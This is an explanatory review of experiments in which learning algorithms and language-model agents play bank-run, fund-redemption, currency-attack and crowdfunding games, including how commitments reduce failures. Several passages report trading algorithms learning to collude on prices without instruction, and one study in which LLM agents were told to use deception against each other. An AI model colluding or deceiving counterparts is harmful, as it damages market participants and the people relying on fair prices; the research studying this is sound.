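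Certainty is less essential, as a probabilistic version of the run-by-default program shows. This version looks for a proof that the other program stays with probability at least q and, if it finds one, stays with probability q itself. When two such programs meet, the probability that both stay is at least 2q − 1, or 80% for q = 0.9. Critch and colleagues think the results might extend to other general reasoners if those reasoners can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about these derivations and the resources they require. Nobody has shown that language models meet these conditions in the required sense.

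The published theorems also cover only pairs of programs. The four steps would work for a larger group in which each program looks for a proof that all the others will stay. But then a single depositor who needed cash would make everyone run, so the programs would have to look for a proof that enough others will stay.

### Running the other program

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), it cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 19 simulations if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. The paper shows that this program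 also cooperates with the proof-based kind, so the owners don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

In the run game, against a partner that always runs, the program would stay alone 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.025. The outcome again depends on a detail of the design, because two copies would always run if the program ran with probability ε instead of staying with probability ε.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that Oesterheld's program may never finish if it simulates more than one opponent running the same program. With three players and ε = 0.05, each program would start 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes programs that do finish with more than two players. It also covers players who can disclose private information on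 condition that the others meet certain terms. Depositors with private estimates of θ would need something like this.

### Tests with language models

Language models can read code without producing a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of the other player's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

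That accuracy is encouraging, but the test used a fixed partner. It did not cover the circular case, in which the partner's choice depends on a prediction of the model's choice.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten rounds of play. Each program received the other's current code as input, and the agents could study the previous round's code before writing the next version. Each agent had one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, do so without exploiting the other agent, or use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist, while in a coin-collecting game the plain payoff maximisers took over. Both games reward exploiting a cooperative partner, so their payoffs differ from those of a run.

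Programs can also fail to benefit from open code because they don't use it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other, in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the programs read each other's code much less after the first round. The agents still adapted to each other, but increasingly by writing programs that responded to the history of play.

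## Simulated investors: learning algorithms and language models in one redemption game

Most programs that manage money can't read each other's code, so they must learn from past payoffs how the others tend to act, or infer it from a description of the situation. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of program in the same run game.

### The fund game

A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them are active and choose at the same time whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay. The other 20 always stay. To pay those who redeem, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, and it needs to sell 1.25 worth of assets to raise 1. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

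(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund and 2 is the return on its investments when θ is 1. In general, the fraction is (N − (1 + λ)W)/(N − W), where N is the number of investors and λ is the extra amount of assets the fund must sell for each unit it raises.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do, so an investor should stay if it expects fewer than 20 redemptions and redeem if it expects more. "All stay" and "all redeem" are both equilibria, but "all redeem" is a coordination failure because each active investor gets 1 instead of 1.2. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues print the upper limit as 0.77). Redeeming is always best below that range, and staying is always best above it.

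If investors see θ only with small private errors, the global-games argument gives a single threshold, which is about 0.572 with these numbers. The two kinds of agent differed from the theory in different places:

| What investors face | Theory | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known θ, no default | Either outcome from 0.5 to 0.76 | All redeem up to about 0.56, then all stay | Some redeem and some stay from 0.5 to 0.76 |
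| Known θ, possible default | Same | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Private errors of up to 0.01 | Threshold of 0.572 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Private errors of up to 0.05 | Threshold of 0.572 | More redemptions than predicted | Close to theory |

### What the Q-learning agents learned

The 30 Q-learning agents start without knowing the payoff formula. In each of 500,000 episodes, an agent sees θ, picks an action, and moves its stored value for that action one tenth of the way towards the payoff (a learning rate of 0.1). At first it picks at random, but the chance of a random pick falls to 37% after 100,000 episodes and to less than 1% by the end. Anand and colleagues repeated the training 25 times.

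When the agents knew θ and the fund couldn't default, they always ended up acting alike, all redeeming from weaker funds and all staying in stronger ones. They switched at the same strength across runs. Anand and colleagues put this threshold at 0.558, where an investor would be indifferent if each of the others were equally likely to redeem or stay, and identify it with the risk-dominant equilibrium. An agent trained alone switched at about 0.5, so the higher threshold reflects the presence of the others.

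The training schedule may explain why the agents settle there. Early on, everyone picks at random, so about half the active investors redeem in a typical episode. At θ = 0.6, staying then pays about 1.08 on average, which is more than redeeming pays. Agents therefore keep staying as the random picks become rarer, and the payoff from staying rises further. At θ = 0.55, staying pays about 0.99 on average, and the agents shift toward redeeming.

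The switching point is given to three decimals, which is more precise than the experiment allows. The experiment tested 25 values of θ, spaced 0.025 apart, so the agents switched somewhere between 0.55 and 0.575. The global-games threshold of 0.572 lies in the same interval. The results therefore don't distinguish between agents that act as if each other investor were tossing a coin and agents that act as if every number of redemptions were equally likely.

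The resulting coordination failure is mild. At θ = 0.55, each agent redeems for 1 but would have received 1.1 if all had stayed.

### How a few losses lead to a run

In a second version of the game, the fund can default. With probability θ it pays those who stay as if it were the strongest possible fund, and otherwise nothing. The average payoff from staying is unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The Q-learning agents instead redeemed at strengths of up to about 0.85, well above the point where staying is best whatever the others do.

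An example at θ = 0.8 shows the cause. If everyone stays, the fund pays 2 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1.6. Suppose an agent has learned this value. At the experiment's learning rate, five defaults in a row reduce it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94. Redeeming is worth 1, so the agent now redeems, although the fund is as strong as it was.

The chance of five defaults in a row starting at any given episode is only about 1 in 3,000, but if the 25 strengths come up equally often, each agent meets a fund of this strength about 20,000 times during training. After the switch, the agent stays only through random picks, about once in every 300 meetings with such a fund by the end of training.

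One unlucky agent could recover quickly if the others were still staying, because a single successful try would pay 2 and bring its stored value back to 1.05. But a default hits the whole fund, so the stored values of all the agents that stayed fall together. Once they have all switched, an agent that tries staying by itself gets only about 1.31 when the fund doesn't default. One success raises its stored value only to 0.98, so it needs a second success before the next default to get above 1.

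Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March introduced the term in 2001, taking it from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. At some strengths, the simulated investors first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. Anand and colleagues think that with enough training, redemption would take over at almost every strength, with θ = 1 as the only truly stable exception.

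They ran the single agent only in the version without default, so their results don't show how much of the excess redemption a lone learner would produce and how much comes from agents lowering each other's payoffs.

### Changing the losses, the learning rate and the queue

The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from a test in which investors who stay recover part of their money in a default. Anand and colleagues lowered the payoff in good episodes to keep the average the same, so only the size of the loss changed. When investors recovered 0.75, the switch from redeeming to staying moved down by about 0.2, to below the point where staying is always best. This is because, by the arithmetic above, it would now take twelve defaults in a row at θ = 0.8 to push the stored value from 1.6 to below 1.

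At θ = 0.8, agents at every learning rate first learned to stay. Faster learners went back to redeeming sooner, while the slowest hardly redeemed at all by the end of training. Anand and colleagues conclude that slower learning only postpones the return to redeeming. The delay could be very long, though, because an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would need 47 defaults in a row to abandon staying, which is practically impossible at θ = 0.8.

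Another test made redeeming risky as well. All the investors were active, and the fund could pay only the first 80% of them if everyone redeemed. The switching point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95, even though redeeming was now riskier. When the fund runs out of money, an investor who stayed gets nothing, while one who redeemed may have been early enough to be paid. In this version "all redeem" is an equilibrium at every θ, so a run on a very strong fund is a coordination failure, whereas in the main version it is a mistake by each agent.

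Noisy private signals also led to more redemptions, even without default risk. When θ is near the threshold, some agents get a bad signal and redeem. This lowers the payoff of those who stay, who then learn to value staying less. The groups settled at partial redemption rather than a full run. In their shorter summary for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues describe Q-learning agents as unresponsive to such signals, but in the paper these agents redeemed more when the signals were less accurate.

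Constant experimentation would let the agents correct their mistake, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money. A trading program may be able to avoid that cost, since an investor who has left a fund can usually look up what the fund went on to earn. The program could use this information to update its estimate of the value of staying, without taking the risk. The simulated agents learn only from the action they took, so the simulation probably exaggerates how long a well-designed trading program would keep making the mistake.

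### Why similar programs sometimes cooperate

Other Q-learning experiments, such as Calvano and colleagues' study of collusive pricing, have found almost the opposite. Anand and colleagues contrast the "win-win" result of such collusion with the "lose-lose" result in their fund.

A model by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, helps to explain the difference. Their Q-learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma and, although defecting always pays more, cooperate much of the time, in a cycle:

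1. While both cooperate, each agent's stored value of cooperating is high.
2. One agent experiments with defecting, earns more, and starts to defect regularly. The other soon does the same.
3. With both defecting, the stored value of defecting falls. Neither agent tries cooperating often, so its stored value hardly changes and remains high.
4. Cooperating now has the higher stored value, and both agents return to it.

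Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents' estimates become linked because each agent's payoffs depend on what both of them do, even though they experiment independently and neither communicate nor punish each other.

Both results depend on an outdated estimate of the payoff from an action that agents rarely try. In the prisoner's dilemma, the estimate for cooperating dates from a time when it had a high payoff, and agents return to it because their estimate for defecting falls once both defect. In the main version of the fund game, the estimate for staying dates from a run of defaults, and the estimate for redeeming doesn't fall because redeeming always pays 1. The same kind of learning error can therefore lead a group to a better or a worse outcome, depending on the payoffs.

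Banchio and Mantegazza show that spontaneous coupling disappears if an agent updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed, for example because it also learns the payoffs of the actions it didn't take. A regulator trying to prevent collusion and a fund trying to prevent needless redemptions might both want this change to the programs. Nobody has shown that it would work in the redemption game, where agents still affect each other's payoffs.

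*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that learning algorithms came to collude in two ways, either by learning strategies that respond to price movements or by learning a self-confirming bias. This bias resembles the hot stove effect, except that the traders profit from it.

### When the cautious choice prevents the crisis

In the fund game, running is the safe action, so a learner that avoids losses makes the fund more fragile. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) studies a game where the risky action causes the crisis. Two Q-learning traders choose whether to attack a currency with a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs C and pays θ if it succeeds, where θ now stands for the pressure on the currency, and not attacking pays 0. For middle values of θ, an attack succeeds only if both traders join.

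"Both attack" and "neither attacks" are equilibria in that range, but here the traders do better in the crisis. The authority defending the currency bears the loss but makes no choice in the game. Traders who miss a profitable attack have failed to coordinate, even though a regulator would prefer that outcome.

When their private signals were inaccurate, Yang's traders attacked less readily than in equilibrium and missed out on profits. Yang (2025) later listed this result as evidence that Q-learning favours safe options, along with a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market-making programs did not undercut each other's prices. When the signals were accurate, however, the traders could settle on a threshold for attacking so low that they lost money on average.

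Yang nevertheless warns that AI traders may make crises more likely, because people in laboratory experiments were even more cautious than the programs when information was poor. The programs could also learn to attack together without any information about θ. Yang contrasts this with an experiment by Kim and Palfrey, in which people who knew the payoffs coordinated on the crisis only 12% of the time. He compares the 12% with a theoretical prediction of 50%, but the existence of two equilibria doesn't imply any particular frequency. In Yang's baseline, θ averages 50 and an attack costs 18, so a trader who thinks the other equally likely to attack or not would expect to gain 50/2 − 18 = 7 from attacking. One would therefore expect agents that favour the risk-dominant outcome, as the agents in the fund did when there was no default risk, to learn to attack without information.

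Yang's traders in the currency game took the risky action more often when they learned more slowly or experimented for longer, and slow learners in the fund game also kept taking the risky action. This prevented a run in the fund but made an attack more likely in the currency game. A regulator would therefore have to know which action exposes the agents to losses before concluding that Q-learning causes runs.

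Yang also tested how the traders use information. More accurate private signals made attacks less likely, so he argues for greater transparency. Public signals made the traders more cautious on average, especially when uncertainty about θ was high, but also made their thresholds vary more across the 1,000 sessions he ran for each setting. The traders could also learn to coordinate on random signals unrelated to the currency, like the sunspots in Diamond and Dybvig's theory.

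### What the language models did

For the LLM agents, Anand and colleagues used R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because researchers can read its full reasoning text. Each of the 30 active investors was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, which contained the payoff formula and an instruction to give a one-word decision. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in its answers, to zero. They ran three rounds at each setting.

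The LLM agents all redeemed from funds with θ below 0.5 and all stayed in funds above the upper limit. In between, only some redeemed, and the share that did fell as the fund got stronger. Partial redemption means some investors choose wrongly. If 15 redeem at θ = 0.6, those who stay get about 1.07, so the 15 would have done better to stay. If 25 redeem, those who stay get only 0.9 and would have done better to redeem.

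An investor needs to know how many others must redeem before staying is no longer worthwhile. The formula gives 20 when θ = 0.6 and 26.7 when θ = 0.7. The reasoning texts contained the correct figure at almost every strength, so poor arithmetic wasn't the problem. The expected number of redemptions differed between texts.

At θ = 0.55, where the break-even number is 13.3, the agents that stayed wrote that everyone would choose the better outcome. The agents that redeemed wrote that everyone would play safe, treated each investor as equally likely to redeem or stay, or considered only the worst case. Each choice was consistent with the agent's written reasoning. For example, if each of the 29 others is equally likely to redeem or stay, an investor should expect 14.5 redemptions, which is enough to make redeeming the better choice.

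Identical prompts can produce different answers even at zero temperature because of tiny numerical differences between calls to the model. Anand and colleagues argue that these differences were enough to determine which approach the model took, since the prompt gave no basis for choosing between several reasonable ones. They also argue that the disagreement shows that the model wasn't simply retrieving a known solution from its training data. This second argument is not very convincing, because all of these approaches appear in textbooks, and a model that recalled a different one each time would produce the same disagreement.

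The prompt also left out that the other active investors were copies of the same model with the same instructions, a fact that might have helped. An agent that knew this could reason that the others would probably reach the same conclusion as it did, and that they would all do better if that conclusion was to stay. Such an agent would be a looser version of the programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

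Default risk hardly changed the LLM agents' decisions. They multiplied the payoff by its probability and compared the result with 1, as the theory assumes. They had never experienced a default, so memories of one could not distort their choices.

### Private signals and the threshold

When each LLM agent got its own noisy signal about the fund, the agents no longer disagreed about how to reason. In the example that Anand and colleagues analyse, all 30 reasoning texts show the agent assuming that the others would redeem if their signals were below some cutoff, and then calculating that cutoff. Redemptions followed the theoretical curve closely, both when signal errors were up to 0.01 and when they were up to 0.05.

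The match in that example was looser. At θ = 0.55 with errors of up to 0.05, theory predicts that about 21 or 22 of the 30 investors will redeem on average, but only 16 did. Chance alone would produce a number that low in fewer than one round in twenty. This was a single round, so it is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves.

The prompt may have made the problem easy to recognise. It specified the range of θ, that all values were equally likely, and the size and independence of the errors, which is the standard textbook version of a global game. The model identified it as one in some of its reasoning texts. Anand and colleagues did not combine private signals with a prompt in everyday language, and they expect more disagreement if the model isn't told how the signals arise. Real investors rarely know how errors are distributed across other people's information.

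Anand and colleagues suggest that private signals could make language models more predictable. As in the basic game, however, a predictable outcome can still be a run. If θ is between 0.5 and 0.572, most or all investors redeem from a sound fund, whereas some would have stayed without the signals.

The LLM agents also responded to illiquidity roughly as the theory predicts. When λ rises from 0.05 to 0.35, the theoretical threshold rises from about 0.51 to 0.61, so investors needlessly redeem from more funds. The simulated redemptions rose similarly. Illiquidity made little difference to Q-learning agents with accurate signals and default risk, because they were already redeeming at almost every strength.

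### Reading beliefs from reasoning text

The account of what the LLM agents believed depends on a second language model. This model was given each agent's prompt, reasoning text and final decision, and was asked to identify the belief about the other investors that determined the decision, the justification for that belief, and a supporting quotation. Another prompt was then used to group the results into a few standard game-theory categories.

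This has an advantage over asking an agent afterwards why it redeemed, because the agent might invent a reason. The share of texts in each category also varied with θ as one would expect. Where one action was best whatever the other agents did, most texts contained no belief about those agents. In the middle range, as the fund became stronger, agents more often wrote that they expected everyone to stay.

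But the method may overstate the link between belief and action. The labelling model was given the decision and instructed to find one belief that led to it, so even a text that discussed several beliefs would get a single label that fitted the decision. A better test would hide the decision from the labelling model and check whether the labels could predict it.

Even accurate labels would describe only the written reasoning, which might not reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the stated belief partway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the belief affects the decision, an agent that was about to stay should often redeem when the new belief is that a run is coming. Until someone does this, the labels are a useful summary of the arguments in the text, but weaker evidence about why the agents acted as they did.

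The wording of the prompt also mattered. Anand and colleagues found no significant difference with a version in everyday language, in which each investor had put $100,000 into the fund. A neutral version, which replaced redeeming and staying with "Action A" and "Action B", led to fewer redemptions, and the agents wrote more often that they expected the good outcome. The payoffs were the same, so the financial wording seems to have made the agents more likely to run.

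Anand and colleagues suspect that training models to match human preferences makes them averse to risk, and that mentioning money brings this out. Their default test counts against this, because risk-averse agents should have redeemed more when staying could pay nothing, and these agents didn't. Descriptions of investors and redemptions may also evoke accounts of panics in the training data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

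### How people play

People in the laboratory don't match either kind of agent exactly. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona chose between options A and B. A paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50. B paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In some sessions everyone knew Y, and in others each person saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10.

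Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and participants found out after each round how many people had chosen B. Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, reports that more than 90% of them used a threshold, choosing A when the number they saw was low and B when it was high. The average thresholds were:

| Payoff of A | People needed for B | Best threshold for the group | Predicted with private signals | Observed, Y known | Observed, private signals |
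|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fewer | 20 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| 20 | More | 20 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| 50 | Fewer | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| 50 | More | 50 | 66.0 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

Thresholds moved in the direction the theory predicts when the payoffs changed, but most were closer to the group's best outcome than the theory predicts. Knowing Y exactly lowered the groups' thresholds by about 3.6 on average. It didn't make the groups less predictable, although the game then has several equilibria. *Sunspots in Global Games*, a later paper on such experiments, describes behaviour in these tests as close to the global-games predictions.

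Heinemann interprets B as an attack on a currency, but B also resembles staying in a fund, because it pays only if enough others choose it. If B means staying, people ran less often than the theory predicts. This may not hold when more is at stake. In the only session with private signals and much larger payments, the average threshold when A paid 20 was 56, above the predicted 41.8, though a result from one session is tentative.

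The thresholds for attacking rose among Yang's programs as private signals became more accurate, as the theory predicts, but people's thresholds did not in an experiment by Szkup and Trevino that Yang cites. A model of human panics could therefore be wrong about automated traders even if the traders face the same payoffs as people.

### How far the results apply to real systems

The students and the Q-learning agents had practice, while the LLM agents made one decision with no feedback. Even when everyone knew the state, both practised groups settled on a threshold, and only the LLM agents disagreed. Anand and colleagues attribute the difference between their Q-learning and LLM agents to the type of program, but the two also differed in experience. LLM agents that saw the results of earlier rounds might settle on one outcome too, though not necessarily the good one, since groups of language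 models fail more often in games with several rounds.

The Q-learning agent is a deliberately simple program that stores a table of values for at most 75 situations. It starts without any knowledge of funds and doesn't use the returns of investments it has left. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of equity trading volume in the United States and other major markets. That figure covers many methods and doesn't show that programs like this one decide when to leave a fund. The hot stove effect is more likely to apply to a program that keeps learning from its own trades, reacts strongly to recent losses, and rarely retries what it has abandoned. A firm could check its own program for these features.

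The language-model results come from one model, R1, mostly in groups of identical copies with identical prompts. R1 already calculated the break-even number correctly, so a newer model that is better at mathematics wouldn't necessarily agree more with its copies. But it might favour one way of reasoning more strongly, and then the copies could all stay or all run at the same θ. Tests with several newer models would show which happens. Anand and colleagues also propose mixing learning programs with language models. In such a group, early redemptions by the learning programs would lower what everyone else gets for staying, and the language models' decisions would depend on whether they expected this.

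## Simulated depositors and lenders: runs over several rounds and commitments that stop them

Real depositors and lenders can watch a run develop and change their minds after seeing how many others have left, which an agent that decides only once can't do. Fu and colleagues built FRAIL, a simulation framework in which groups of language models decide over several rounds, and every withdrawal changes the bank or borrower that the remaining agents face. It includes a bank run, a debt rollover and a crowdfunding campaign.

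### The three games

In the bank run, fifteen depositors have 15 units in a bank, or about 1 each. The bank holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if the bank keeps them to the end but only 0.85 if it sells them early. In each of twelve rounds, a depositor can stay or permanently withdraw its whole deposit at face value. Depositors who stay to the end get 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank can pay out at most 3.75 per round. It fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the final value of its assets no longer cover what it has promised the remaining depositors.

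If nobody leaves, the bank ends with 18.17 and owes 16.71. Early asset sales reduce this margin, and eliminate it once depositors have withdrawn 8.48 units, a little over half the total. If nine of 15 depositors with equal balances leave, the other six get about 0.82 each. Staying therefore gains 0.11 if the bank survives and loses at least 0.18 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the bank has more than about a 60% chance of surviving. A full run leaves depositors with 0.93 on average, compared with 1.114 each if nobody leaves.

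In the debt rollover, eight creditors have each lent 1 unit to a borrower. Two loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or roll the loan over for another round at 2% interest. The borrower has 0.2 in cash, and its first assets don't pay out until round 4. To repay anyone before then, it has to sell assets at 0.70 per unit. The borrower becomes insolvent once two creditors demand repayment before round 4, so it is much more fragile than the bank.

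In the crowdfunding game, fifteen investors with 1 unit each have nine rounds to pledge, and a founder can launch a project once pledges reach 14 units. A launched project pays 1.15 in the next round, and if it never launches, investors get their pledges back. Money left in a bank account earns 3% per round, while pledged money earns nothing. A pledge therefore pays better than idle cash only if the launch comes within two rounds, so each investor has a reason to let others pledge first.

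Fu and colleagues tested seven models that were available in September 2026. All the agents in a group used the same model, and the researchers ran five episodes of each combination of model, game and remedy. No prompt told the agents to destabilise anything.

### Failures without a remedy

When agents had no way to make commitments, the bank failed in 27 of 35 episodes (77%) and the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 (83%). The crowdfunding project failed to launch in 8 of 35 (23%). The models differed widely, as the number of successes out of five shows:

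| Model | Bank survived | Borrower repaid | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

DeepSeek's depositors hardly ever withdrew, while the bank failed every time with four other models. Five episodes are enough to show that this difference is real, because the 95% intervals for the survival rate don't overlap (57% to 100% for DeepSeek, 0% to 43% for those four). But when DeepSeek played the creditors, the borrower defaulted every time, so its success in one game didn't extend to the other. DeepSeek is also harder to compare with the other models because it ran with low reasoning effort, since at its default setting the reasoning often didn't finish within the length limit.

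Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for five of the eight failed launches. Its investors earned almost exactly what idle cash would have paid, so they apparently left their money in the bank. Missing this opportunity was much less costly than a bank failure.

All the agents in each group were copies of one model, so the results don't show what a mixed group would do. Seven depositors who never leave would keep the bank solvent whatever the other eight did. Seven DeepSeek depositors would therefore be enough if they still stayed after seeing others leave, but in their own groups they almost never saw anyone leave.

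### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to make binding commitments. Agents could always choose whether to join, but the simulator enforced the result, so a committed depositor couldn't withdraw.

With paid commitments, the bank or borrower (also played by the language model) offers money to agents who promise to stay for a set time. They can't back out, and they receive the money only if the bank or borrower survives. With agreements, the bank or borrower asks agents to sign without payment. Signers can leave after one round's notice and can see how much money the agreement covers. With coalitions, the depositors or creditors organise themselves. Members see each other's balances and can vote to announce their total to outsiders. In the bank game, leaving the coalition takes three rounds, and former members can't rejoin.

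All three reduced the share of episodes that ended in failure:

| Game | No remedy | Paid commitments | Agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

The ranking of coalitions and agreements is less certain than the table suggests. Coalitions saved 26 banks and agreements saved 25, though the banks that survived with coalitions lost less to early asset sales. In the debt rollover, agreements were ahead by two episodes. A harsher version that Fu and colleagues ran with four of the models provides better evidence. In that version, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks and agreements saved 6. In its debt rollover, agreements saved 16 of 20 borrowers and coalitions saved 5.

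The reversal may occur because two early demands for repayment are enough to make the borrower fail, so the creditors whose loans come due first have to commit at once. A borrower seeking an agreement can approach them directly, while a coalition depends on their joining unprompted. Fu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they conclude more generally that the best remedy is the one that covers a game's most vulnerable early rounds.

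The effect of each remedy also depended heavily on the model. All nine bank failures with coalitions occurred with the two GPT-5.6 models, while the bank survived all 25 episodes with the other five models. With coalitions, GPT-5.6 Terra saved three banks out of five in the harsher version but none in the main version. With so few episodes, results for a single model and remedy can easily mislead.

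Payment was the weakest remedy in both games where agents could run. Promised payments count as debts, and the bank starts with a margin of only 1.46. Promising 0.10 to each of the fifteen depositors would make it insolvent before anyone left, so the bank made few offers. Committed deposits averaged 8.9 units with payments, 10.2 with agreements and 11.9 with coalitions.

Fu and colleagues summarise this as "communication trumps compensation", but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Agreements and coalitions also lock up money, and no version let agents talk without committing. All three remedies gave agents some news within the same round, whereas agents without a remedy saw everything a round late. Fu and colleagues suggest a comparison with equally timely information but did not run one. In crowdfunding, moreover, the most projects launched with payment. It was the only remedy that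 got Claude Sonnet 5's investors to launch, and it did so in all five episodes.

### Why early commitment matters

Episodes succeeded 82% of the time when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within the first three rounds, and 37% of the time when they committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues attribute this to confidence, since agents have less reason to leave when they see that others have committed. One depositor using Claude Sonnet 5 cited the 5.6 units already under an agreement as a reason to stay and estimated its own chance of withdrawing at 5%.

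The locks themselves explain much of the effect in the bank game. The bank fails only after depositors withdraw 8.48 units, so a run can't make it fail while more than 6.52 units, or 43% of deposits, are locked in. Promised payments raise this threshold. Coalitions locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round alone. The level of commitment that Fu and colleagues associate with success is therefore almost the same as the level that protects the bank from a run, unless enough members later leave.

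They also report that depositors outside a coalition gave an average withdrawal probability of about 20%, while without any remedy the average rose towards 53%. This fits their explanation, but the 53% is partly due to their averaging method, which keeps a failed bank's last value in the average for all later rounds. Without locks, the bank would still fail if every depositor had a 20% chance of leaving each round, because 59% would be gone after four rounds.

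Early commitment was also not randomly assigned. A model inclined to stay may also be inclined to commit early, which would produce the same association. Among bank episodes with some remedy available, survival still rose from 58% where early commitment was lowest to 91% where it was highest, but this comparison doesn't control for differences between models. An experimenter could settle the question by locking in a random share of deposits at the start and telling only some groups about it.

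### Do final withdrawals cause the failures?

The simulator uses the withdrawal probability that each agent gives to decide at random whether it withdraws. An answer of 5% probably means that the agent is almost sure to stay. But withdrawals are final, so if every depositor answered 5% in every round, only about 54% would be left after twelve rounds.

If each depositor had a constant 5% chance of withdrawing in each round, withdrawals would average 6.9 units, less than the 8.48 needed to make the bank fail. But in about one episode in five, nine or more of the fifteen depositors would leave by chance, which is enough to make it fail. At 8.5% per round, 77% of banks would fail without any depositor reacting to another, the same failure rate that Fu and colleagues found.

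An easier version of the game helps to test this explanation. The assets pay 1.18 instead of 1.131 and the bank starts with 1.5 in cash, so by the same accounting it can survive until about 11.5 units have gone. If all deposits were equal and depositors ignored each other, the failure rates would be:

| Chance of withdrawing in each round | Depositors gone after 12 rounds | Banks failing, main version | Banks failing, easier version |
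|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| 8.5% | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| 11% | 75% | 95% | 47% |

The four models that played both versions lost 19 of 20 banks in the main version and 17 of 20 in the easier one. A constant 11% chance of withdrawing would account for the 19 failures, but then only about half of the banks should have failed in the easier version. The debt rollover results are further evidence against random withdrawal. Of the 29 defaults, 26 had happened by round 4, and creditors make few decisions before then. To produce that many by chance, creditors would need about a one-in-three probability of demanding repayment each time their loans came due.

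Small leftover probabilities therefore don't explain most of the failures, but they may start some of the runs. A depositor who leaves by chance can force the bank to sell assets, and the others see the withdrawal in the next round. The depositors' prompt also includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Fu and colleagues mention a version in which agents would choose an action outright, but haven't run it. The probabilities that agents gave in the first round, before they could react to each other, would also be informative.

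Fu and colleagues chose parameters that would let the bank comfortably survive if depositors coordinated but would probably make it fail if they didn't. The 77% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often AI depositors would bring down real banks.

Theory predicts a run even in the easier version. If depositors chose only once and considered every share of runners equally likely, as an agent at the cutoff does in a global game, staying would be worth about 0.87 in the main version and 0.97 in the easier one, compared with about 1 for withdrawing. A better test of whether language models are unusually prone to runs would use a bank strong enough that theory predicts depositors will stay.

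### Why groups fail more often over several rounds

In the one-shot fund game of Anand and colleagues, language models often split between redeeming and staying. FRAIL continues for more rounds after such a split. If a quarter of the remaining depositors leave in each round, 58% are gone after three rounds and the bank fails. Depositors who have left cannot return, even if everyone else now wants to stay.

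The two studies also used different models, told the agents different things, and had them answer in different ways, so comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. FRAIL's bank depositors also don't know how many rounds remain. Running the same models on the same bank with one round and then with twelve would be more informative.

Having several rounds could also help in principle. The limit on withdrawals keeps FRAIL's bank from failing in the first two rounds, so a depositor could wait and see what the others do. But the same limit makes waiting risky, since the bank may fail before it processes a later request.

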